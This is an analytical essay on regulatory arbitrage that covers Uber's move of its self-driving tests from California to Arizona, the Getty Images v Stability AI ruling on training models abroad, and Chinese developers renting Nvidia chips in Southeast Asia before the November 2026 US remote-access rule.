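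The text partly supported Uber's reading, since it excluded driver-assistance systems that need constant monitoring. But companies test self-driving cars because the cars are not yet reliable enough to drive unwatched. Under Uber's reading, a company with poor software could test it on public roads without a permit, and would need one only once the software was good.

No court ruled on the argument. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of the 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, according to KQED's *Uber to State*. The DMV's director promised to speed up an application if Uber made one. The next morning the cars left for Arizona by truck, Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*.

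Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California's bureaucracy. In 2015 he had presented his executive order on self-driving cars at a joint press conference with Uber, according to Harris in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*.

### The two states' rules in 2016

Arizona officials advertised the difference in rules. The state transport department's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said companies needed "no special permits or licensing".

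The table compares the two sets of rules. California's are in the full text that accompanies Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014). Arizona's come from the 2015 order, which the Department of Energy summarises in *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, summarises in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

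| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | yearly permit from the DMV | ordinary vehicle registration |
| Safety driver | in the driver's seat, controlling the car or actively monitoring it | a licensed operator, inside or outside the car |
| Driver's record and training | licensed for three years, a nearly clean record and a company training course | no special requirement |
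| Testing before road use | under controlled conditions that resemble the road | no special requirement |
| Ability to pay for a crash | proof of $5 million in cover | no special requirement |
| Crash reports | to the DMV within 10 days if anyone is hurt or property is damaged | no special requirement |
| Disengagement reports | yearly | none |

A disengagement happens when the self-driving software fails or the driver has to take over for safety. California required companies to file a yearly report giving the number of disengagements each month, their causes, the miles each car drove and how long drivers took to take control. Officials could therefore see how often a company's software failed, but the NTSB cites the criticism that a developer could lower its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

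### What the permit would have cost

The application fee for 16 cars would have been $200, with $150 covering the first ten and $50 the other six. Uber would also have had to prove it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or, if its net worth was high enough, a certificate of self-insurance. It would have had to train its drivers, but Levandowski said they were already highly trained.

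The delay would have been short. The rules gave the DMV ten days to tell an applicant whether its paperwork was complete, and The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reported that Uber could be testing again within 72 hours. Uber did not start carrying passengers in Arizona until February.

In the earlier inequality, C and D were both small, while Uber had to pay for the move and give up its riders in San Francisco, so moving just to avoid the permit made little financial sense. Uber may have wanted to keep its disengagements private, or feared that calling its cars autonomous would bring them under later rules too. It also wanted different rules, and in its launch announcement it praised Arizona, Nevada, Florida and Pittsburgh as "pro technology" and hoped California would take a similar view. It may have left partly to put pressure on the state.

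If so, the pressure failed. Uber obtained the permit for two cars on 8 March 2017, eleven weeks after its fleet left San Francisco, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). The original 16 cars stayed in Arizona. Over the next year Uber tested about 20 Volvos in California, Automotive Fleet reported, so it could evidently operate under the rules it had refused to accept.

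### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

- About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
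- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, so it relied on the operator to act.
- About 1 second before the impact, the operator looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

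Uber's software could not predict a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. A camera filmed her, but managers rarely checked the footage.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because of her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs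 and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

In its detailed findings, the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process before the crash and for creating none afterwards. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before any testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and it did not treat Arizona's leniency as the main cause of the death.

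California's rules might not have saved Herzberg. They also allowed a single operator, and the operator in Tempe was licensed and trained. They would have required her to monitor the car actively, but Uber's policy already banned phone use while the car was moving, and she ignored it. California required a training course for drivers but no plan for catching those who stopped paying attention. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules improve safety.

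### Suspension and withdrawal

Uber stopped testing in every city immediately after the crash, according to Fortune (2018). Eight days later Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, calling the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. The state's transport director confirmed the suspension the next day in Halikowski (2018), *ADOT director's letter to Uber halting autonomous vehicle tests*. As with "Kid Nation", the host state acted only after the event. The suspension applied only to Uber, and in November 2019 the NTSB found that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

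California's DMV had no authority over what Uber did in Tempe, where the crash happened, but it could take that conduct into account before granting Uber a new permit for California's roads. Uber's existing permit was due to expire on 31 March 2018. The DMV told Uber that any new application would have to address the investigations in Arizona, as Governing reported, and Uber let the permit lapse.

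Uber resumed testing in December 2018 in Pennsylvania, which had no guidance on such tests when the company first came to Pittsburgh. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance they issued in July 2018. Pennsylvania's permit is voluntary, but Uber applied for one. The company put two operators in each car and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour, compared with a speed limit of 45 at the Tempe crash site.

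### Driverless cars in 2026

California tightened its rules again on 28 April 2026, and Uber's 2016 argument would now fail. The new definition in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers any car "designed with the goal" of driving itself, even if it can't do so yet, and a test car counts as autonomous whether or not someone is monitoring it.

A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Ordinary cars need 50,000 test miles at each stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe enough. A robotaxi service needs separate approval from the state's utilities commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules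 Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The DMV no longer requires disengagement reports. Companies instead report system failures, hard braking during tests, total miles and cars that get stuck in traffic, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet, area or hours; before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

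Arizona still relies mostly on what companies tell it. Under an order that Ducey signed 17 days before the Tempe crash, a company that tests with nobody in the car must confirm to the state in writing that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, can stop safely if the system fails, and comply with registration and insurance law. In 2019 the NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these statements. A 2021 law wrote much of the order into statute, and the timeline in ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* shows no permit system since. Arizona acted earlier than California on traffic offences. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the 2018 order let police cite a company whose driverless car broke the law. California introduced a notice for this purpose only in 2026.

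The self-driving industry stayed in California despite the state's stricter rules. Companies with California permits drove more than nine million test miles there in the year to November 2025, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now carries more than a million passengers a month in the state. But at least one developer, Pony.ai, moved its operations out of California after the DMV had twice taken away its permission to test, and it now operates in China.

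Permits have not prevented every serious injury either. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in California after another driver knocked the person into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

### The road as the film set

Like a film shoot, Uber's tests had to happen in a physical place, and the cars, the operator and the victim were all on the same road. California's testing rules covered only the state's public roads, so they stopped applying once the cars left the state, even though Uber was still a Californian company. Section 11756 keeps California's child labour rules in force on some out-of-state shoots, but the state had no equivalent for self-driving tests.

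Unlike a film, a taxi ride has to be sold where it takes place. Uber could avoid needing the permit only by giving up Californian riders, and to serve them again it would have had to bring cars back and get the permit.

A self-driving car company can move its software more easily than its service. It can improve the software on Arizona's roads, where Arizona's pedestrians bear the risk, and then install it in cars in California. California's 2026 rules partly allow for this. A developer of self-driving trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver before it may test without one, but only 100,000 of those miles have to be in California. It can drive the other 400,000 in Arizona, under Arizona's rules.

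## Training outside Britain: Getty Images v Stability AI

Stable Diffusion, an AI model that makes images from written prompts, was already trained when it reached British users. Its developers had trained it partly on pictures from the websites of Getty Images, a photo agency, without Getty's consent. In January 2023 Getty sued Stability AI, the English company behind the model. Getty later dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in Britain. On 4 November 2025 the High Court judge Joanna Smith dismissed the rest of the copyright case (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025).

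### Why the place of copying matters

Copyright is territorial: a photographer owns a separate right under each country's law, and treaties oblige most countries to protect foreign authors as well as their own. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives owners the exclusive right to copy their work in the United Kingdom. If someone copies a London photographer's picture in Virginia, American law decides whether that was an infringement, even if the copier is also British. The law that applies depends on where the copying takes place, just as California's ordinary limits on film sets depend on where the filming takes place.

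Training an image model involves copying a great many images. LAION, a German non-profit, had published a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The list does not contain the images themselves, so the developers had to download them, store them on rented Amazon servers and make temporary copies in the memory of the training chips. Stability said that all of this happened on servers outside the United Kingdom. A cloud customer's choice of server region therefore also determines which country's copyright law applies to those copies.

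### The claims Getty gave up

Getty could not see where Stability's computers were, so it argued by inference that the training had happened in Britain. According to Bird & Bird, Stability's solicitors, Getty relied on facts such as the company's British registration and the developers it employed in Britain. Stability asked the court in 2023 to reject the claim without a trial, but Smith let it continue.

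Getty then needed evidence from Stability. Getty's technical expert explained that developers often do early work on a desktop or laptop. A single laptop in London might therefore have mattered. A Stability employee had searched for the laptops available to the company in Britain, but accepted in cross-examination that his method was flawed. Stability also decided not to call Richard Vencu, who had worked on its training infrastructure. These gaps in the evidence did not prove that anyone had copied Getty's pictures in Britain.

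Getty dropped its claim about the final training runs before the trial and the rest shortly before closing speeches. In a letter of 20 June 2025, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty said the decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence". Smith made no finding about where the training took place, since neither side still needed one. She later had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could say she had decided them. Whether training on copyright works without a licence infringes British copyright therefore remains open, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out.

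| Claim | What Getty had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | someone copied its pictures in Britain to train the model | abandoned for lack of evidence |
| Outputs | the model produced images that copied its pictures | abandoned after Stability blocked the prompts in question |
| Database right | Stability took material from Getty's picture database | abandoned with the training and output claims |
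| Secondary infringement | the model was an "infringing copy" that entered Britain | dismissed, with permission to appeal |
| Trade marks | British users generated images with Getty's or iStock's watermark | succeeded in small part |
| Passing off | Stability misled the public about a link with Getty | left undecided |

### Importing the weights

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule in British law for goods made abroad. Under the 1988 act, a person infringes copyright by importing an "article" into the country, other than for private use, or by distributing one in the course of business, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

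The test is whether making the article in Britain would have infringed copyright. A factory that presses unlicensed DVDs in a country that doesn't protect the film breaks no law there, but a shop that knowingly imports the discs into Britain for sale can't rely on that, because pressing them in Britain would have been an infringement. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights likewise became infringing copies when people downloaded them in Britain, because training the model there would have meant copying Getty's pictures without a licence. If Getty was right, a developer would gain nothing by moving the training abroad unless it also kept the weights out of Britain.

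Stability answered that weights are not an "article", because they are information rather than a physical object, and not a "copy", because they contain no pictures.

#### An article can be intangible

Smith rejected Stability's argument about the word "article". The act does not define the word, and people use it for intangible things, such as an article of faith, as well as for an article of clothing, so she looked at how the act uses it. The act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but courts normally read a statute in the light of later technology, and she saw no reason to treat cloud storage differently. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever someone made an electronic copy and passed it on electronically.

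This part of the judgment also applies outside AI, so a dealer who sends pirated films into Britain as downloads can't escape the import rule merely because no disc crosses the border.

#### Weights that never held a picture

Getty lost over the meaning of the word "copy". It argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved infringement, and relied on the act's wording about how an article is made. It did not argue that the model stored Getty's pictures. Stability replied that an article must be a copy to be an infringing copy.

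Both sides drew on a 2004 case brought by Sony's games company, in which the court decided that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held copyright data. Getty stressed that judge's remark that an article becomes infringing because of how it is made. Smith instead emphasised that the chip had contained a copy, however briefly, whereas the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. Exposure to copies during training had altered the weights, but the result was a record of patterns.

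The sizes of the files support her description. Thomas Brox, Stability's technical expert, put the full set of downloaded images at about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early versions at 3.44 gigabytes. Dividing the weights by the number of images gives

3.44 billion bytes / 5.85 billion images ≈ 0.6 bytes per image

That is less than one letter of text usually takes up, so the model can't have stored all the pictures, though it could have stored a few. Both sides' experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to pictures in its training data, mainly those that appear there many times. But Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of its works, and Smith found no evidence that it had.

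Getty's barrister also argued from the purpose of the law, saying that copyright owners need protection from people who carry out infringing acts abroad and then import "the fruits of those acts". Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the import rule to catch a model that is not an infringing copy. This is rather circular, since the dispute was about what Parliament meant by "infringing copy".

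A better reason for her conclusion is that Getty's reading might extend too far. Suppose an illustrator abroad photocopies a hundred pictures without permission, studies them and paints something new. If any infringement during the work were enough, the painting might be an infringing copy on arrival in Britain, even though it resembled none of the hundred. Getty could answer that the illustrator's photocopying comes before the painting, whereas copying is part of training. It did say that the copying and the making of the model coincide. It is hard to tell whether that difference should matter from the wording of the act, which Parliament passed long before anyone made products this way.

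### The same servers under two laws

In case a higher court disagreed with her, Smith also considered whether Stability would be liable if the weights were infringing copies. She concluded that it would be, for the versions it had released for download. She accepted that downloading counts as importing, and found that people in Britain had downloaded these versions many times, perhaps millions. She also found that Stability knew, or had reason to know, that the training data came from the internet without the owners' consent.

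The result would be different for DreamStudio, a website that runs Stable Diffusion on Stability's computers abroad. Customers type a prompt in Britain and receive only the finished image. No copy of the weights enters Britain, so Getty accepted that nobody had imported them. Smith wrote that a remote service like this could never infringe the import rule, however a court reads "infringing copy".

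A developer could therefore avoid the rule even if Getty won its appeal, by training the model abroad, keeping the weights there and selling access over the internet. Most leading commercial models already work this way. The companies most exposed to the import rule are those that publish their weights, even though the download is free.

Getty did better with trade marks. Pictures on its websites carry a watermark with the name Getty Images or iStock, and some versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with distorted copies of these watermarks. Trade mark law applies to the use of a mark in Britain, so the location of the training did not matter. Smith found that Stability had infringed the iStock marks through images made with early versions on its hosted services, and a Getty mark through images made with version 2. The copyright rule on imports did not apply to DreamStudio because its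 servers were abroad and the rule required a copy of the model to enter the country. Trade mark law still applied because it depended on what British users saw.

The victory was small, resting on three example images, and Smith could not tell how often users had produced anything similar. There was no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated such a watermark with the later versions, and Stability was not responsible for the first version because German researchers had released it on their own web pages. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions concerned.

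### The appeal and the American case

Both sides claimed to have won, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Stability said the judgment resolved the copyright concerns at the core of the case. That was premature, because on 16 December Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said that no court had considered how the phrase applies to an AI model and that reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026).

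One of Getty's grounds of appeal, according to Slaughter and May, is that Smith gave too little weight to the act's wording on imported articles. Burges Salmon say the main question is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

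Even if Getty loses, Smith's reasoning allows for a claim over a model that has memorised particular works. *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, by Ives, Houston and Barker, contrasts her judgment with a Munich court's ruling a week later against OpenAI, in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and treated the memorised text as a copy inside the model. The two courts disagree less than it appears, because GEMA argued that the models contained its members' works, while Getty made no such argument about Stability's model.

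Getty can also sue where the copying took place. Its parallel case against Stability was still undecided in a federal court in Northern California when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote about the British judgment. According to Travers Smith, Getty said it would use findings of fact from London in the American case, such as the finding that its works had been used in training. Stability asserted in its London defence that the training took place in the United States. That helped it against British copyright law but makes it harder for the company to deny that American law applies.

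American law has a broad defence called fair use, in which courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If the defence covers this training, Getty may have no copyright remedy in either country for the copying itself. Otherwise, training abroad did little for Stability beyond moving the claim to a different court.

### Was it arbitrage?

The early history of Stable Diffusion gives an ordinary explanation for where it was trained. The model grew out of research by academics in Munich and Heidelberg. They had already published an earlier model when Stability gave two of them remote access to its Amazon cluster, which it said it had set up to support academic and non-profit researchers. One of the two, Robin Rombach, later joined Stability as head of research but stayed in Germany. On this account, German scientists used American machines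 that a British company paid for, and nobody moved a project out of Britain.

The company was certainly aware of copyright issues. In an internal chat on 7 June 2022, two months before the release, staff and the founder, Emad Mostaque, discussed removing watermarks from the training data. They also considered training only on works in the public domain, depending on how a "PR/legal fight" went. One person predicted that people would complain about their work being used without payment. But in the messages that Smith quotes, they discuss which pictures to use, and nobody suggests choosing a country for its copyright law.

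The choice of the United States is itself some evidence against a legal motive. In 2022 no American court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use. A developer looking for a safe place to copy pictures could have found clearer rules in Asia:

- Japan's copyright act has, since 2019, allowed people to use works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the content, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Commercial developers can rely on it.
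- Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, also by companies. The developer must have lawful access to the works, but a contract can't take the permission away.
- Britain has had a narrower exception since 2014, which covers data analysis only for non-commercial research.

Stability never said that it had trained the main versions in the case in Japan. Its head of data strategy worked for its Japanese subsidiary, but he joined in October 2023, after those versions had been trained. No major developer is known to have moved its training to Japan or Singapore to use these exceptions. The exceptions may have made some projects there easier, but the largest clusters were elsewhere.

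Stability's decision to train outside Britain was probably not arbitrage by Victor Fleischer's test, because nothing in the case suggests that it would have trained the model in Britain if British copyright law had been different. The "Little House on the Prairie" producers in Winnipeg were in a similar position.

The next developer may choose where to train with the judgment in mind. In *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI*, the law firm Briffa reads it as reassurance for companies that train outside Britain. In the earlier inequality, the cost of moving is close to zero for a company that rents its machines and would have used foreign ones anyway. The company loses no sales, because it can still offer the finished model to British customers. The probability of a penalty under British copyright law is also low while the judgment stands. Even a modest saving on licences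 would then favour training abroad, but that saving disappears if the other country requires licences too.

British ministers could also give developers less reason to train abroad by relaxing the law at home. They opened a consultation in December 2024, and the option they then preferred would have let companies train on copyright works unless the owner objected. The outcome was still pending when Travers Smith wrote about the judgment in November 2025. A new exception of this kind would, however, remove much of the protection that Getty wanted to enforce.

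### A film made abroad and shown at home

British lawmakers have another option, which has a precedent in film law. The Cinematograph Films (Animals) Act 1937 bans the public showing of a film if its makers caused an animal cruel pain or terror to get a scene, whether they made the film in Britain or elsewhere. The ban's purpose is to control what happens on the set, but it depends on where the film is shown, so a director can't avoid it by filming in Spain. New Mexico had no similar rule that could have kept "Kid Nation" off the air.

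Getty in effect asked the court to read the import rule in the same way, as a ban on bringing in a product because of how someone made it. Smith read it as a rule about what the product contains. A film of an injured horse would pass her test if all that mattered was whether the reel physically contained a horse.

Parliament could follow the pattern of the 1937 act and bar companies from offering an AI model in Britain, by download or as a hosted service, if training it the same way in Britain would have infringed copyright. The EU already asks developers that sell models there to have a copyright policy, wherever they train them. A British ban would remove the advantage of training on foreign servers, though some developers might withhold their models from Britain instead of paying for licences.

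It would also be harder to enforce than the rule on animals, because a censor can often see a horse fall on the screen and ask how the director filmed it, but nobody can tell whose photographs a model was trained on by looking at its weights. Getty had an unusual advantage because the model reproduced its watermark, yet Stability still conceded only that it had used "at least some" images from Getty's websites. After almost three years of litigation, Smith declined to estimate how many, and said the evidence would not have allowed her to. After the judgment, Getty urged governments to make developers disclose more about their training data.

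## Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

Unlike Stability, several Chinese developers do seem to have trained their models abroad because of a rule. American export controls stopped them from buying the best AI chips, which the American company Nvidia designs, but not from renting the same chips in another country. They rented the chips in Southeast Asia, and the US government did not act against the practice until November 2026.

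### Why renting was legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, began the controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It first barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China and added the A800 and H800 a year later, Asia Times reports.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply restricted chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if it is located elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company therefore couldn't get round the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

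Renting was different because the bureau did not regard it as an export. An engineer in Hangzhou could log in to a server in Malaysia and use its chips without their leaving the country. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

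Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides the gap in two. Chinese companies could rent from data centres in third countries or in the United States. The bureau could have closed the first gap by attaching conditions to chip exports, but it didn't. It had few tools to close the second, because selling chips to a company that uses them in the United States is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably used both routes but preferred third countries, where American agencies find it harder to collect intelligence.

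### From the chip order to the finished model

A typical deal had four steps:

1. A company from outside China bought Nvidia chips and installed them in a data centre, for example in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It needed no American licence to bring them there.
2. A Chinese developer leased the machines. The operator kept the chips, so nobody had sold them to a Chinese company. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing in contracts of five to seven years.
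3. The developer sent over its software and training data, and the job ran on the leased machines. The data did not have to travel by cable. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers.
4. The developer copied the finished weights to wherever it wanted to use them, including China.

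Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that the American rules restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. A developer could therefore train on American chips in Johor and answer its Chinese users' requests with Chinese chips at home.

The developer combined jurisdictional and categorical arbitrage by moving its training to another country and renting chips instead of buying them. It had to do both, because the rules kept even rented chips out of China and also stopped Chinese subsidiaries from buying them abroad.

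### Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were among the Chinese groups training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relies on two people with direct knowledge of the matter. They described a steady increase in offshore training after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. A data centre operator in Singapore called the business "all legally compliant". Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to requests for comment.

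Other reports support the two unnamed sources, whose word alone would be weak evidence. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model. That is $80,000 per chip, or about $1.80 per chip per hour if the contract lasts five years.

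DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for good, cheap models, was an exception. It trained in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, according to people familiar with the company. It was also working closely with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help adapt its models to Chinese chips. Although DeepSeek is only one company, it is a useful comparison because it faced the same laws and many of the same competitors as Alibaba but already had the chips.

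The timing and the DeepSeek exception suggest that the developers would probably have trained in China if they could have bought the chips, which would make this arbitrage by Victor Fleischer's test. Not all their computing abroad is arbitrage, however. Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve cloud customers outside China, and would want some machines near those customers anyway.

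A Chinese developer that obeyed the chip controls at home had to train on weaker chips. In the inequality for the decision to move, the saving was the extra time and money this took, plus whatever the developer lost by having a worse model. The cost of moving was mainly rent. The developer kept its customers, and the expected penalty was close to zero because the deal was legal.

China's own rules limited how much training developers could move abroad. Companies may not take private data out of the country, so a developer adapting a model to a Chinese client's records had to do that part of the training in China.

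The United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China while the rentals continued. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Asia Times reports that the United States now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 but not of the more advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese developers that want Blackwell chips therefore still have to rent them abroad. Asia Times also reports that Beijing told its technology companies to consider domestic chips first.

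The conditions in the Federal Register required the buyer of such a chip to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Ten months before the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Malaysia, it was therefore worried about remote users of chips it allowed into China.

### The case for closing the gap, and against

The simplest argument for closing the gap is that a chip too dangerous to sell to a Chinese developer is also too dangerous to rent to one, since the developer can train a leading model over the internet. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on the subject, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls.

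Supporters also argue that closing the gap would strengthen Washington in negotiations. The Trump administration has used its power over chip licences to secure access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. A licence to buy chips is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent better ones. Their commercial argument is that cheap access to American computing helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that paid to develop the technology first.

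Opponents also argue, in Tan's account, that Washington should save its leverage. It can cut off cloud access quickly if China's AI becomes more threatening, but only once, and using the threat early would encourage Beijing to speed up its own chip production. China could also retaliate. In 2025, it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and the extension of US export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

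Both sides' claims about leverage depend on how soon Chinese chips catch up with Nvidia's. If they will soon be nearly as good, the threat of a cut-off weakens each year Washington waits. If they will lag for a long time, Washington can wait without losing that leverage, though Chinese developers will keep gaining from the rented chips in the meantime.

Another argument for leaving the gap open is that US intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese customers' work when those customers use American clouds. American law lets the agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The argument is weaker for rentals from a Malaysian company in Johor, because the agencies may not be able to compel it to hand over information.

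Tan also reports doubts about the scale of the problem, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is a fair point about the largest models of 2026, but it does not apply to Tencent's 15,000 chips, and the large developers matter most.

One objection is that the countries hosting the data centres would lose business. Another is that foreign operators might buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, although Tan notes that China has few to spare for export. The rule would also be hard to enforce. The bureau already struggles to police shipments of physical chips, so cloud companies would have to do most of the customer checks. Customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a training job over several data centres.

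Tan leaves the argument unsettled but concludes that if Washington keeps trying to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access as well.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives had already tried to close the gap in 2024 by passing a Remote Access Security Act, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

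The bill would redefine "export" to include remote access to computing, which would give the bureau authority over both gaps. If the bureau issued regulations, cloud companies would have to check that their customers were unrestricted or had a licence, whether the machines were in Johor or Virginia. Companies that did not comply would face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would not require the bureau to issue regulations, so the bill could also serve as a threat.

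Tan argues for closing both gaps together, because applying controls only to foreign data centres would give Chinese developers a reason to rent from American ones instead.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect without the usual comment period beforehand. The rule came into force on 19 November. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

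The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main controls. The table also draws on two summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

| | Remote access | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
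| Where it applies | data centres "wherever located" | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | supplying advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo | sending advanced chips to one of the five countries, or transferring them within it |
| What decides a company's nationality | its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters | the same |
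| Threshold | more than 12 million units of processing performance | none for the amount of computing |
| Main exception | commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users | American companies and their subsidiaries, if the supplier files monthly reports |

The remote-access control depends on two connecting factors, the input (American chip technology) and the identity of the user (a Chinese customer). It applies wherever the data centre is. Johnson's article describes it as a control on data centres in embargoed countries, but under that reading a Chinese company could keep renting chips in Johor, which the rule is meant to stop.

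A control that covered only the five listed countries would have been easy to avoid and would have encouraged Chinese developers to rent elsewhere, much as Georgia's stricter film rules left producers free to go to Utah. Tencent's deal, for example, is in Japan, which is not on the list. But the first control depends on who the customer is rather than where the chips are, so the Japanese provider may need a licence too.

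The rule does not ban rentals. Officials will consider applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many they approve.

#### How much computing is 12 million?

The threshold is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200's is about 36,000. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or 333 B200s.

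The time a training run would take on that much computing is

t = 16 × F / (P × 10¹² × u)

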